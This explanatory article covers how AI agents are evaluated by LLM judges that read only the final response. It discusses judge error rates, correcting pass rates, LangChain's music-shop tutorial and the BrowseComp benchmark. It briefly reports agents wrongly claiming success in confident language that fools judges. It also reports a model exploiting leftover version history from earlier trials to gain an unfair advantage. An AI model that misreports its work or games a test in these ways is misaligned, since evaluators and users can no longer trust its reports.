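# Black-box evaluation of an AI agent's final response by LLM judges

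## What it means to judge an agent by its final response

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that works in a loop, calling tools such as search engines and databases and reading the results until it gives the user a final response. One way to measure how often an agent does its job is to examine only that response and ignore the steps that led to it. Testers call this black-box evaluation. The final response is usually free text, which a simple program cannot mark reliably, so testers often give the marking to a second LLM, with a prompt that asks whether the agent did what the user wanted. This second model is called an LLM judge.

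### The agent loop

A language model alone produces only text, so it can describe sending an email but needs a tool to send one. Anthropic's documentation page *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the developer lists the available tools and their arguments, and the model writes a structured request for one of them. Ordinary software then runs the request and returns the result.

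Suppose a traveller asks an airline's agent to book the cheapest morning flight from Boston to Chicago on Friday.

1. The harness, which is the software around the model, combines the traveller's request with the list of tools and sends both to the model.
2. The model replies with a tool call: search for flights, with Boston, Chicago and Friday's date as arguments.
3. The harness runs the search, adds the result (three flights, the cheapest at 7:40) to the conversation and queries the model again.
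4. The model makes a further call, this time to the booking tool, with the flight number and the traveller's name. The harness runs it and adds that result too.
5. The model replies with text and no tool call: "Your flight has been booked." This is the final response, and the loop ends.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The closing message may answer the request or ask the user a question. Either way, it shows that the model has stopped calling tools, and nothing in the basic loop checks whether the message is true. Anthropic lets developers cap the number of turns an agent may take, and a run that hits the cap ends with no final response, so a tester has to decide beforehand how to score it.

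An agent can take many steps that a black-box test ignores. A quick question may need two or three turns, while coding agents that resolve issues in a software project often take more than 40 steps, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026).

### Response, transcript and end state

After an agent tries to book a flight, a tester can grade three things. The final response is the message the traveller reads. The transcript, which many papers call a trace or trajectory, is the full record of the run, with every message, tool call and tool result. The end state is what is now true in the airline's systems. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses a flight-booking agent to distinguish the final response from the end state. The agent may finish by telling the user that the flight is booked, but the outcome, Anthropic's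 term for the end state, is whether a reservation exists in the database.

Judging an agent by its final response, its transcript or the end state can give different results. If the booking tool returns an error and the model overlooks it, the transcript contains the error and the database contains no reservation, yet the agent tells the traveller that the flight is booked. An agent can also book the right flight after a dozen needless searches, which leaves a good response and a good end state but a wasteful transcript. Or it can book the right flight and then misstate the departure time in its response.

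How much a judge can learn from the final response depends on the task. If the traveller only asks which morning flight is cheapest, the response is the agent's entire output, and a judge that knows the right answer can grade it. If the traveller asks for a booking, the output is the booking itself, and the response only reports on it. Bolin makes the same point about coding agents, whose main output is often the code they leave on the user's machine. For such tasks, even a judge that reads text very well may lack the evidence to tell whether the agent succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that judges do appear to rely on confident closing language when agents wrongly claim success.

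### LangSmith's three kinds of test

LangSmith is a platform for testing applications built on language models. Its maker, LangChain, distinguishes three kinds of agent test.

| Test | What goes in | What comes out | What the evaluator compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final response | The user's request, plus a list of tools if the agent has no fixed set | The agent's last message | The message with the job the user set, often by means of an LLM judge |
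| Single step | The input to one step: the request alone, or the request and earlier steps | The model's reply at that step, usually a tool call | The chosen tool with the expected tool, and sometimes the arguments |
| Trajectory | The same input as for the final response | The list of tool calls | The calls with an expected sequence or set |

A single-step test is quick, because it needs only one call to the model, and it shows where an application goes wrong. Its test data is harder to produce, because to examine the twentieth step of a run, the tester must first supply a plausible record of the previous nineteen. LangChain's tutorial *Evaluate an agent* applies all three tests to an agent that queries a database. The single-step test checks only whether the agent's first call asks for the list of tables. The trajectory test has three levels of strictness, which require the agent to make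 all the expected calls in any order, to make them in order with extra calls allowed, or to make exactly those calls.

Testers disagree about how much the path should count. Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced. It finds checks for an exact sequence of calls too rigid because agents regularly reach the goal by valid routes that the test's designer did not foresee. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) agrees that a test with a single expected path misjudges other good paths, and that listing every good path takes too much work, but it points out that two agents with equal scores on their final answers can differ greatly in how they reached them. Huo and colleagues go further and argue that many failures show up only in the transcript. For example, an agent might make a correct booking but read another customer's file along the way, which its owner would want to know about. LangChain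 treats the three tests as complements, which seems right.

An experiment on phone-operating agents suggests how much accuracy a judge loses by seeing only the end of a run. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs on Android phones and had people label each one a success or a failure. A simple judge given only the last screenshot matched the human label in 80.5% to 85.5% of runs, depending on the model behind it. With 48 screenshots spread over the whole run, accuracy rose by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points. A last screenshot is better evidence than a last message because it shows the phone itself rather than the agent's account of it.

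### Black boxes and test oracles

The term "black box" comes from software testing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *black box testing* both as a method that examines what an application does without looking at its internal workings and as a method that assumes no knowledge of those workings. Developers who test their own agents usually fit only the first definition, because they have the transcript and choose not to grade it.

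Any test also needs a way to tell right behaviour from wrong, called a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys the ways of obtaining one. For a program that squares numbers, the oracle is a formula: the output must equal *i*² for any input *i*. Most software has no such formula, so a person has to judge the output. Barr and colleagues count everything a tester can observe as possible evidence, including the contents of a database. Checking the airline's reservation table is therefore as much a black-box check as reading the agent's message, and grading the final response alone uses only part of the evidence that a black-box test allows.

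Agents make the oracle problem worse. Huo and colleagues observe that the same request can produce different but equally acceptable responses across runs, and that what is acceptable may depend on who asked, since a product manager and a technical lead may need different answers to the same question. A rule strict enough to catch errors can easily reject good responses. Even a check of the end state can define success wrongly. Anthropic reports that tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, marked a run by its model Claude Opus 4.5 as a failure after the model found a loophole in the airline policy and used it to get the user a better result than the designers had planned for.

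### Code, model and human graders

Anthropic sorts graders into three types. Code-based graders compare strings, run software tests or query a database. They are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they fail when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. Model-based graders, the LLM judges, follow a prompt that often contains a rubric (a written list of criteria). They can handle free text and nuance, but they cost more than code, can give different verdicts on the same response, and need calibration against people. Human graders set the standard for the other two, but they are slow and expensive. They also sometimes disagree. In the study by Wang and colleagues, pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 88.4% of runs before they discussed the disputed ones.

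LLM judges suit final responses because they can recognise the same fact in different words. A string comparison would fail to match "You're on the 7:40 from Logan" with "Your plane leaves Boston at twenty to eight". Anthropic still advises using code wherever code can do the job. In its example of a customer who wants a refund, an LLM judge assesses whether the agent was sympathetic and explained the resolution clearly, while code checks the database to see whether the refund went through. Anthropic also recommends letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, which may be the only honest answer if all it sees is "Your flight has been booked".

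### The judge's two error rates

A judge that gives pass-or-fail verdicts can make two kinds of error. The **false pass rate** is the share of bad runs it passes, and the **false fail rate** is the share of good runs it fails. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it never accepts wrong behaviour (a false pass rate of zero) and complete if it never rejects right behaviour (a false fail rate of zero). They note that an oracle cannot, in general, be both.

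A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. Wang and colleagues examined the runs that nearly all their judging methods got wrong, and found that one underlying model tended to fail good runs while the other tended to pass bad ones. Changing the model behind the judge may therefore change the scores even if the agent stays the same.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out what the errors do to a score. Let θ be the true share of good responses, *a* the false pass rate and *b* the false fail rate. The share that the judge passes will on average be

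*p* = (1 − *b*)θ + *a*(1 − θ).

In one example, a judge passes 30% of bad responses and fails 10% of good ones. If half of an agent's responses are good, the judge correctly passes 45% of all responses and mistakenly passes another 15%, so the agent scores 60%. If 90% are good, the agent scores 84%. The score is accurate only when 75% of the responses are good. It is too high when fewer are good and too low when more are. The judge's errors also shrink the differences between agents, so a true gap of ten percentage points appears as a gap of six.

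Knowing the two rates lets us reverse the calculation: θ = (*p* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*), provided that *a* + *b* < 1. To estimate the rates, people must label a sample of responses that the judge has also graded. In one case that Lee and colleagues work through, a confidence interval narrower than ten points requires about 200 of these labels, no matter how many responses the judge grades on its own.

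This correction depends on using the right rates for each agent. Suppose agent A succeeds in 60% of runs and reports its failures plainly, so the judge passes only 20% of its bad runs. Agent B succeeds in 50% of runs but always sounds confident, and the judge passes half of its bad runs. With a false fail rate of 10% for both, A scores 62% and B scores 70%. Taking the majority verdict from several judgments would not help, because repetition removes random errors but not errors the judge makes every time.

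### With and without a reference answer

A tester can give the judge a reference answer, or ask it to grade from the request and the criteria alone. A reference answer is a known good answer to compare with the agent's response. LangChain points out that reference answers exist only for test questions that someone has prepared, so judges that need them cannot grade live conversations with users.

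References often help LLM judges when they are available. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) compares 11 judge models on five datasets. One method that bases the verdict on a strong reference reached 77.7% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for a standard prompt without a reference. Another such method raised the average agreement between pairs of judges from 76.6% to 81.4%, and the weaker models gained most.

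A reference can also mislead a judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measures judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good outputs that a judge passes and the share of bad ones that it fails. Guessing scores 0.5. On questions with one correct answer, judges scored 0.645 with no evidence, 0.852 with the relevant background text and 0.919 with the reference answer instead. Part of this gain is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference. On summaries of articles, judges scored 0.769 with the article but only 0.552 with a reference summary instead, slightly worse than the 0.565 they scored with neither. One good summary leaves out much that another may properly include, and the reference led judges to mark correct sentences as errors.

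The reference answers that raised scores in the 11-judge comparison probably served as examples of quality rather than as the only record of the facts, which would explain why they helped in open-ended work. The cheapest Friday flight is a good reference answer for testing an agent, but a sample itinerary for a week in Chicago is risky if the judge treats every difference from it as a mistake.

### Three costs

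LangChain names three drawbacks of testing an agent by its final response, and each leaves a question that only actual tests can answer. First, every trial (one run of the agent on one task) lasts until the agent finishes, so testers have to find out how much time and money a stable score takes. Second, the test shows only that the last message was wrong, so developers have to find another way to trace the cause of a failure. Third, many different responses can satisfy some tasks, so testers have to work out how to define success.

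## A music shop's support agent: from test question to score

Another tutorial by LangChain tests a support agent for a digital music shop. The code includes everything a final-response test needs and is short enough to follow from the first question to the score. It also contains a few mistakes, which show how a test can go wrong even when the agent works correctly.

### The agent

The shop's records come from Chinook, a sample database of a digital media store. Customers can ask about songs, albums and artists, or request a refund. A small language model classifies each message as a music question or a refund request.

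Questions about music go to a model that works in a loop with three tools for looking up tracks, albums and artists. For refunds, a model extracts the details from the customer's message, and ordinary code handles the rest. If the customer has given an invoice number, the code refunds the purchase by deleting it from the database. If the customer has given only a full name and phone number, the code lists that customer's purchases and asks which ones to refund. Otherwise the agent asks for more information.

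The code also writes the refund message by inserting the amount into a fixed sentence. This is safer than having a model write it, since a model might generate a message confirming a refund that never happened.

### Five questions and their reference responses

The test dataset has five rows. Each contains a customer's message, a reference response, and a list of expected steps for the separate trajectory test.

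| The customer's message | The reference response |
|---|---|
| Asks how many songs the shop has by James Brown | "We have 20 songs by James Brown" |
| Gives the name Aaron Mitchell and asks for a refund | Asks for a phone number, an invoice number or the numbers of the purchased items |
| Gives the same name and a phone number, and asks for a refund on Led Zeppelin purchases | Lists two Led Zeppelin songs and asks which to refund |
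| Asks who recorded *Wish You Were Here* and what other albums of theirs the shop has | "Wish You Were Here is an album by Pink Floyd" |
| Asks for a full refund for invoice 237 | "You have been refunded $0.99." |

In the two rows about Aaron Mitchell, the agent's final response is a question to the customer. The test stops there, so it doesn't show what the agent does after Mitchell chooses a song.

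The Pink Floyd reference answers only half of the customer's question, so an agent that ignores the request for other albums would match it perfectly. The last row's refund for invoice 237 is $0.99 in the walkthrough but $2.97 in the complete script at the end of the same page, so an agent that refunds the right amount must fail against at least one of these references.

Wrong references are common in larger datasets too. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 200 questions from four established question-answering datasets and discarded 39 because the reference answer was wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders, reports that wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a well-known coding test. A judge that compares responses with a wrong reference will fail good responses, even if it reads them carefully.

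### What goes in and what comes out

In LangChain's scheme, the input is the user's request, plus a list of tools if the agent receives them at run time. The music shop agent's tools are part of its code, so its input is only the customer's message.

A general-purpose agent needs the list of tools because the right response may depend on it. If a customer wants a refund for invoice 237 and the test supplies a refund tool, the agent should make the refund. If the test supplies only search tools, the agent should tell the customer that it can't. The tester therefore has to store the tools with the request and write a reference response that fits both.

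A short piece of code, the target function, sends the customer's message from the dataset to the agent, waits for the run to finish and returns only the last message. It discards the rest of the run, including which tools the model called and what they returned. Only the judge receives the reference response, because the agent could copy it.

LangSmith runs the five questions, up to four at a time. The tutorial runs each question once, although a stable score requires repeated trials.

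### Pretend refunds and clean environments

Refunding invoice 237 would normally delete a record. To prevent this, the target function switches the agent to a test mode, in which the refund code looks up the invoice total, skips the deletion and returns the amount as if the refund had gone through. The test therefore can't show whether real refunds work. If a bug stopped the code from deleting anything, the agent would still get full marks.

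Test mode is also easy to forget, because the refund code treats every request as real unless the tester switches test mode on. The tutorial's own trajectory test sends the same five messages with test mode off, so running it deletes invoice 237 from the tester's copy of the database. If the tester then repeats the final-response test, the agent can't find the invoice and reports a refund of $0.00. The judge fails this response, even though the agent hasn't changed.

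Each trial therefore needs a clean environment. Anthropic warns that leftover files, cached data or exhausted memory can make several trials fail for the same reason, so they are no longer independent evidence about the agent. Leftover data can also raise scores. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history from earlier trials.

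LangChain's *Evaluating Deep Agents* (2025) describes isolating each test of a coding agent in its own temporary directory. For agents that depend on outside services, it recommends recording the services' replies once and replaying them in later tests, which is also faster and cheaper. LangChain now offers a fresh sandbox for every trial, so hundreds can run in parallel without affecting each other.

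The music shop's database is a single file, so a tester could copy it for each trial. The agent could then make a real refund on the copy, and code could check that invoice 237 is gone and every other invoice remains. This would test more than the pretend refund does, with almost no extra work.

### The judge's prompt

The tutorial's prompt tells the judge to act as a teacher grading a quiz. The judge receives the customer's question, the reference response (labelled as the ground truth) and the agent's response (labelled as the student's). It has to apply three criteria:

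1. Grade only the factual accuracy of the response, compared with the reference.
2. Make sure that the response contains no conflicting statements.
3. Allow extra information, provided that it is accurate relative to the reference.

The judge must return two fields, an explanation of its reasoning and then a verdict of true or false. The order matters because a language model writes text from beginning to end, so it can use the explanation to reach the verdict only if the explanation comes first. The tutorial's code keeps only the verdict, but the explanation is worth saving too, in case someone disputes a grade.

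The instructions are not quite consistent. The prompt requires a correct response to meet all the criteria, while the description of the verdict field accepts one that is "mostly or exactly correct". If the agent names Pink Floyd correctly but lists one album the band never made, the response should fail under the prompt but could arguably pass under the field description.

The criteria also suit some rows better than others. When Aaron Mitchell gives only a name, the right response is to ask for details, which leaves few facts to check. It is unclear whether the agent passes if it asks for a phone number but doesn't mention the invoice number. Anthropic suggests that two experts working independently should reach the same verdict on a good test task, so this one probably needs a clearer rule, such as "the response must ask for at least one detail that would let the refund go ahead".

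Langfuse's *Agent Evaluation*, a guide from another maker of testing software, replaces the reference response with a list of facts. In one example, a user asks how long the platform keeps its records of agent runs. A good response must say that it keeps them indefinitely by default and that users can set their own policy. The judge checks whether the response includes both facts. Such a list would fix the Pink Floyd row, because the tester could add each of the other albums. But Langfuse's prompt doesn't forbid conflicting statements, so a response with both facts and an invented third one might pass.

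The tester scores the agent by averaging the verdicts, counting true as 1 and false as 0. An agent that passes four of the five questions scores 80%. One changed verdict moves the score by 20 percentage points, so the tutorial's dataset is too small to compare two versions of an agent unless they differ greatly. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures a good start.

### Four replies to one question

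The James Brown question has a short factual answer, so a simple program might be able to grade it. The table below compares three graders on four invented replies. Exact match requires the reply to be identical to the reference, "We have 20 songs by James Brown". Keyword match requires it to contain "20" and "James Brown". The last column gives the verdict the tutorial's prompt calls for.

| Reply | Exact match | Keyword match | LLM judge |
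|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded: "There are twenty James Brown tracks in our shop." | Fail (wrong) | Fail (wrong) | Pass |
| Extra detail: "We have 20 songs by James Brown, all from *Sex Machine*." | Fail (wrong) | Pass | Pass |
| Wrong number: "We have 12 songs by James Brown and 20 by Marvin Gaye." | Fail | Pass (wrong) | Fail |
| Evasive: "We have lots of James Brown! Which song are you after?" | Fail | Fail | Fail |

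Exact match rejects two good replies. Keyword match rejects one good reply and accepts a bad one. The tester could add "twenty" to the keywords, but the agent might write "a score of tracks" next time, and every added word creates new ways for a wrong reply to pass. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a model that may answer "the FBI" or "F.B.I." when the reference is "Federal Bureau of Investigation".

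An LLM judge can handle this variety, though the extra detail about *Sex Machine* is harder to grade. The tutorial's agent makes this claim in a sample run, but the reference mentions no album. The judge therefore has no evidence for or against the claim and might pass it even if it were false.

Ho and colleagues measured how well different graders agree with people. They collected answers from eight models to the 161 questions left after they removed the bad references, and labelled all 1,288 answers by hand. They calculated the correlation between the human labels and each grader's verdicts, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Exact match averaged 0.22 and a measure of word overlap averaged 0.40. The best of three LLM judges averaged 0.85, and the weakest, a much smaller model, averaged 0.65. Exact match did badly partly because it rejected answers over trivial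 differences, such as "93.5%" where the reference had "93.5". The judges did well on numbers and dates and less well on job titles, where it is harder to say which answers are equivalent.

Simple rules rarely pass a wrong answer. *Checking the Checkers* reports that on one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based grader produced 10.4% false fails and no false passes. In an audit of 226,000 answers that such graders had rejected, 38.5% were correct. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest using an LLM judge only when exact match fails. This saves money and prevents the judge from rejecting a reply identical to the reference.

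### Grading the result and not the path

The tutorial's trajectory test shows why a list of expected steps is a poor measure of success. For the Pink Floyd question, it expects the agent to use the album tool. But the track tool also returns each song's artist and album, so an agent could find the band and its other albums with it alone. The customer would get the same answer, but the agent would get only half marks. The complete script also expects a tool called "lookup_tracks" for the James Brown question, but the real tool is called "lookup_track", so no agent can get full marks on that row.

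Other evidence supports Anthropic's point that agents often find valid solutions that a test's author did not foresee. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a manual check of the scripts that grade OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop computer tasks. The reviewers found no errors among the runs the scripts had passed, but they found that some of the runs the scripts had failed were successful. In one of these, the agent did the task by typing commands instead of using the graphical interface.

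In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 496 runs from four sets of tool-use tasks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them, or 18.5%. One cause was what the paper calls trajectory lock-in, where a test accepts only the path its author had in mind. Another was scoring only the agent's answer.

*AgentLens* (2026) makes path tests more flexible by merging at least two successful runs of the same task into a tree, whose branches represent different strategies. Its software also detects when two commands do the same thing. This is fairer than requiring a single expected path, but the tester needs those runs for each task before testing can begin, and the tree may still lack a new strategy.

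The main argument against grading only results is that an agent can work badly and still get the right result. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) examined 1,294 successful runs by agents that operate graphical interfaces. In 663 of them, or 51%, the agent strayed from a sensible course or repeated itself at least once. A two-second detour may not bother a customer, but the shop will care if detours double its bill. To track this, the tester can record the time, cost and number of tool calls for each run without prescribing which calls the agent makes.

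Some steps are part of the job. The tutorial's agent doesn't verify who is asking for a refund, but a real shop would insist on it. Anthropic's example refund test requires the agent to call an identity check, even though Anthropic advises against testing for a fixed sequence of calls. These positions are compatible because the shop can require an identity check before every refund and let the agent choose its other steps.

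### Improving the judge

Anthropic has four main pieces of advice on LLM judges, and the tutorial's judge could benefit from all of them.

One option is to use code where possible. For invoice 237, a program could extract the amount from the agent's reply and compare it with the total in the database. The tester would then not need to type a reference amount. Typing them by hand is how the page came to have two. Vaghasiya and colleagues built a test called Tool-Veritas on the same principle. Code first checks whether the required changes took place. An LLM judge then assesses things like the quality of the agent's explanation, but it can't overrule a failed check. The combined verdicts agreed with experts' verdicts 95.5% of the time.

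Where a judge is necessary, Anthropic recommends using a separate one for each criterion. When the tutorial's judge fails a reply to the Pink Floyd question, the verdict alone doesn't show whether the agent named the wrong band, contradicted itself or left out the other albums. Three judges, each checking for one of these errors, would show which occurred, but would require three model calls.

The judge should also be able to answer "Unknown". The tutorial allows only true and false, so the judge must guess whether all 20 James Brown songs come from *Sex Machine*. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) points out that a forced verdict looks the same whether or not the judge had good grounds for it. The paper's method accepts a verdict if the judge is confident and otherwise lets the judge search the web. The music shop's judge could search the database instead. Testers should count any remaining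 "Unknown" verdicts separately and have a person settle them, because counting them all as failures would lower the agent's score when the judge merely lacked evidence.

Finally, the tester should calibrate the judge against human experts, who label a sample of responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the judge passes 20 of 100 responses the experts labeled bad and fails 5 of 100 they labeled good, its false pass rate is 20% and its false fail rate is 5%.

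The experts need access to the facts. If they see only the agent's message and the reference, they may make the same mistakes as the judge, which would make the judge look better than it is. In the study by Vaghasiya and colleagues, the experts read the whole run, including the tool results and any changes to the environment. They spent about 10.8 minutes on each task. At that rate, 200 labels take 36 hours. Anthropic says that occasional human checks are enough once a judge has proved reliable.

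### Correcting the pass rate

The tester can now put these two error rates into the correction formula from the previous section:

true rate = (observed rate − false pass rate) / (1 − false pass rate − false fail rate)

Suppose the judge passes 70% of the agent's responses, with a false pass rate of 20% and a false fail rate of 5%. The true pass rate is then (0.70 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.05) = 0.50 / 0.75, or about 67%. As a check, if about 67 of 100 responses are good, the judge passes about 63 of them and about 7 of the 33 bad ones, for a total of 70.

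Rogan and Gladen proposed the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the test results and the error rates. In our example, if the judge graded 1,000 responses and people labelled 100 good and 100 bad ones, the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 74%.

People could get an interval of about the same width by labelling 200 random responses and using no judge at all. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses. None gave a more precise estimate than human labels alone, though one did on another dataset. A judge is more useful when testers can reuse its error rates to score new versions of the agent without further labelling, though reusing them is risky.

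#### When the correction breaks down

With small samples, the formula can give impossible results. If the agent passes all five of the tutorial's questions, its estimated true pass rate is 107%. Lee and colleagues cap such values at 100%, but the capped value is still uninformative.

The correction also becomes unstable if the judge can hardly tell good responses from bad ones. The divisor in the formula, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad responses equally often. If J is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that a judge's overall accuracy can hide this problem. If an agent is right 90% of the time, a judge that passes everything is 90% accurate, but its J is 0, so no correction is possible.

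As the previous section explained, a judge's error rates can differ between agents, and this can reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points lower because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's (J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen). Correcting both scores with the same error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful.

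Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++. It starts with the share of good responses in the human-labelled sample, then adjusts it by the difference between the judge's pass rates on the full test and on the sample. If the judge is weak, the method gives this adjustment little weight and relies mainly on the human labels. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. It also needs a separate human-labelled sample for each model.

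The labelled responses must also be about as hard to judge as the ones in the test. When *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied error rates from a full dataset to easier parts of it, the correction overcompensated. The paper treats the corrected scores as a warning sign rather than as usable estimates. The share of good responses can differ between the labelled sample and the test, as Lee and colleagues show. A tester may therefore label equal numbers of good and bad responses even if the agent usually succeeds, as long as the judge makes errors at the same rates in the labelled sample as in the test.

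The music shop therefore needs some new labels for each new version of the agent, particularly if its replies have become longer or more confident. Fiedler advises testers to publish the judge's two error rates, the size of the labelled sample and a confidence interval, and to state whether the score is raw or corrected. If the judge has a low J, or a very different J for two agents, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method that gives the most favourable number.

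## BrowseComp and MCP-Atlas: checking answers against known facts

The music shop's test compares five responses with five reference answers, and two well-known benchmarks do the same on a much larger scale. BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in April 2025, requires the agent to find one short fact per task that is hard to find on the web. MCP-Atlas, which the data company Scale AI published in February 2026, requires several facts per task and gives partial credit. In both benchmarks the agent only has to find information, so its final response is the only thing to grade.

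### Questions that are hard to answer and easy to check

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which presents a reworked version of the benchmark, describes them as deliberately difficult for both people and models, but with short answers that are easy to verify.

*Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training search agents, gives an example of a question that is hard to answer but easy to check. It asks for the release year of a film featuring the actors who played Ivan Locke in *Locke*, Winston Churchill in *Darkest Hour*, and Charlie Croker in the 1969 film *The Italian Job*. The agent has to identify Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine and then compare their films. Any two of them share several (Hardy and Caine are both in *Inception*, for instance), but all three appear together only in *The Dark Knight Rises*, so the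 answer is 2012. The agent needs several searches to find that year, but a judge only has to compare it with the reference answer.

The Bathys paper turns this into a rule for generating questions. Let *C*₁, *C*₂ and *C*₃ be the sets of films that fit each of three clues. The films shared by any two sets must have at least two different release years, and exactly one film must belong to all three sets. The first condition stops an agent from skipping a clue, and the second leaves the judge a single correct answer. The software then makes the clues vaguer, for example by replacing an exact date with a range. Each change could make a second answer valid, so a separate agent searches for other valid answers before the question is accepted.

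*HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) applies BrowseComp's design to 13 languages and to evidence in videos, maps and scanned books. Human writers start from an answer and its evidence and work backwards to a question. A second person then looks for other answers that fit. If there are any, the writer adds a detail to rule them out, which the paper calls a fingerprint. For example, a question might specify that a book contains exactly 13 illustrations of cats, which identifies the book but is no help in searching for it.

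### How the judge compares two short answers

The judge receives the question, the agent's full response and the correct answer. *DAGent* (2026), a paper on planning for research agents, prints its BrowseComp-Plus judge prompt, which follows the benchmark's own grader. The judge first extracts the final answer from the response, or writes "None" if the response doesn't commit to one. It then explains whether the extracted answer differs meaningfully from the correct one, and gives its verdict.

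Extraction makes the judge grade the answer the agent chose. If the correct answer is 2012, a response that considers 2012 but settles on 2010 fails, even though a keyword match would pass it. If the response is "either 2011 or 2012", the judge should extract "None" and fail it, because it doesn't give an exact answer.

Under the prompt, the judge should fail an answer only if it is factually wrong, contradicts the reference or lacks essential identifying information. "The summer of 2012" should therefore pass. A response that gives both the film's title and the year should also pass, because the judge prompt in *ContextBudget* (2026) explicitly allows correct extra detail. "Michael" would fail if the reference were "Michael Caine", because too many people share the name.

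Numerical answers are harder to check because the judge has to determine from the question whether a number measures something or identifies it. The DAGent prompt allows a small margin of error for numerical problems, which makes sense for a distance or a population. But if the correct year is 2012, an answer of 2011 is wrong even though it is within 0.05%. A judge that allows too little margin rejects correctly rounded figures.

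BrowseComp also asks the agent to state its confidence as a percentage, which lets testers measure calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. BrowseComp-Plus reports that GPT-4.1 with a basic search tool answered 14.6% of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 69%. An error that large at such low accuracy must come from overconfidence. GPT-5 with a better search tool had an error of 9%. A confident tone has little effect on a judge that has a reference answer, because the judge only has to check whether the agent's extracted answer matches it.

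#### How often the judge is wrong

Most published checks compare one judge with another. Aji and colleagues let each model grade its own answers, which would be risky in a test of writing quality. Regrading 3,384 verdicts with other judges changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.80 percentage points, which they attribute to the short, unambiguous reference answers. *ContextBudget* reports a difference of under 1% between two judges given the same prompt. These figures suggest that the choice of judge has little effect on scores for BrowseComp-style questions, though two judges can make the same mistake. *ContextBudget* also cites the creators of BrowseComp-Plus as reporting that the judge's verdicts closely match human ones.

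A judge's errors are easier to see when answers are longer. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested a judge on questions about statutes. Both the judge and human raters had the official answers, and they agreed on 88.3% of responses. The raters accepted 72.0% of responses, while the judge accepted only 62.1%. The judge failed 15% of the responses the raters accepted (false fails) and passed about 3% of those they rejected (false passes). It tended to reject answers that were consistent with the official one but less specific. BrowseComp leaves less room for this error because each answer is a single fact, such as a year.

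### Scores close to the limit of the answer key

BrowseComp is now nearly solved. OpenAI's figures from September 2026, as reported by the software company Vellum, are 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 90.4% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel, which tracks benchmark results, put GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra at 92.2% in July and also lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 90.8%. Much smaller models are not far behind. The larger of the two Bathys models, which has 27 billion parameters and which anyone can download, scores 80.5%, although its test setup lets the agent check its own work and try again.

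With 1,266 questions and a score of about 91%, chance alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 points either way, so leading scores of 91.5% and 90.4% are hard to tell apart. Developers also choose their own search tools and budgets for the test, which adds to the uncertainty.

Errors in the answer key are now about as important as errors by the agents. *FineVerify* (2026) introduces a method for checking search agents' answers against each part of a question, and uses it to look for mistakes in 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions. Two reviewers inspected each flagged case and confirmed ten errors, or 5% of the questions. Some questions contradicted their own evidence and others had more than one valid answer. The reviewers didn't check the cases that weren't flagged, so there may be more errors. In the original BrowseComp, the Bathys team found misspelled references and a question with a second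 valid answer.

The 5% is striking because people had already checked BrowseComp-Plus. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking whether documents supported each answer, and 830 of the 1,005 questions they examined passed. The other 175 aren't necessarily wrong, since the students most often rejected a question because they couldn't find enough evidence in a reasonable time. But the original BrowseComp is unlikely to have a lower error rate than the filtered set. If about 5% of its references are also faulty, an agent that always gives the true answer might score only 95%, and an agent that scores 99% would be reproducing some of the mistakes.

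The format itself still has room for harder questions. On HyperBrowseComp the best of five models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered 31.7% correctly.

### MCP-Atlas: several facts from real tools

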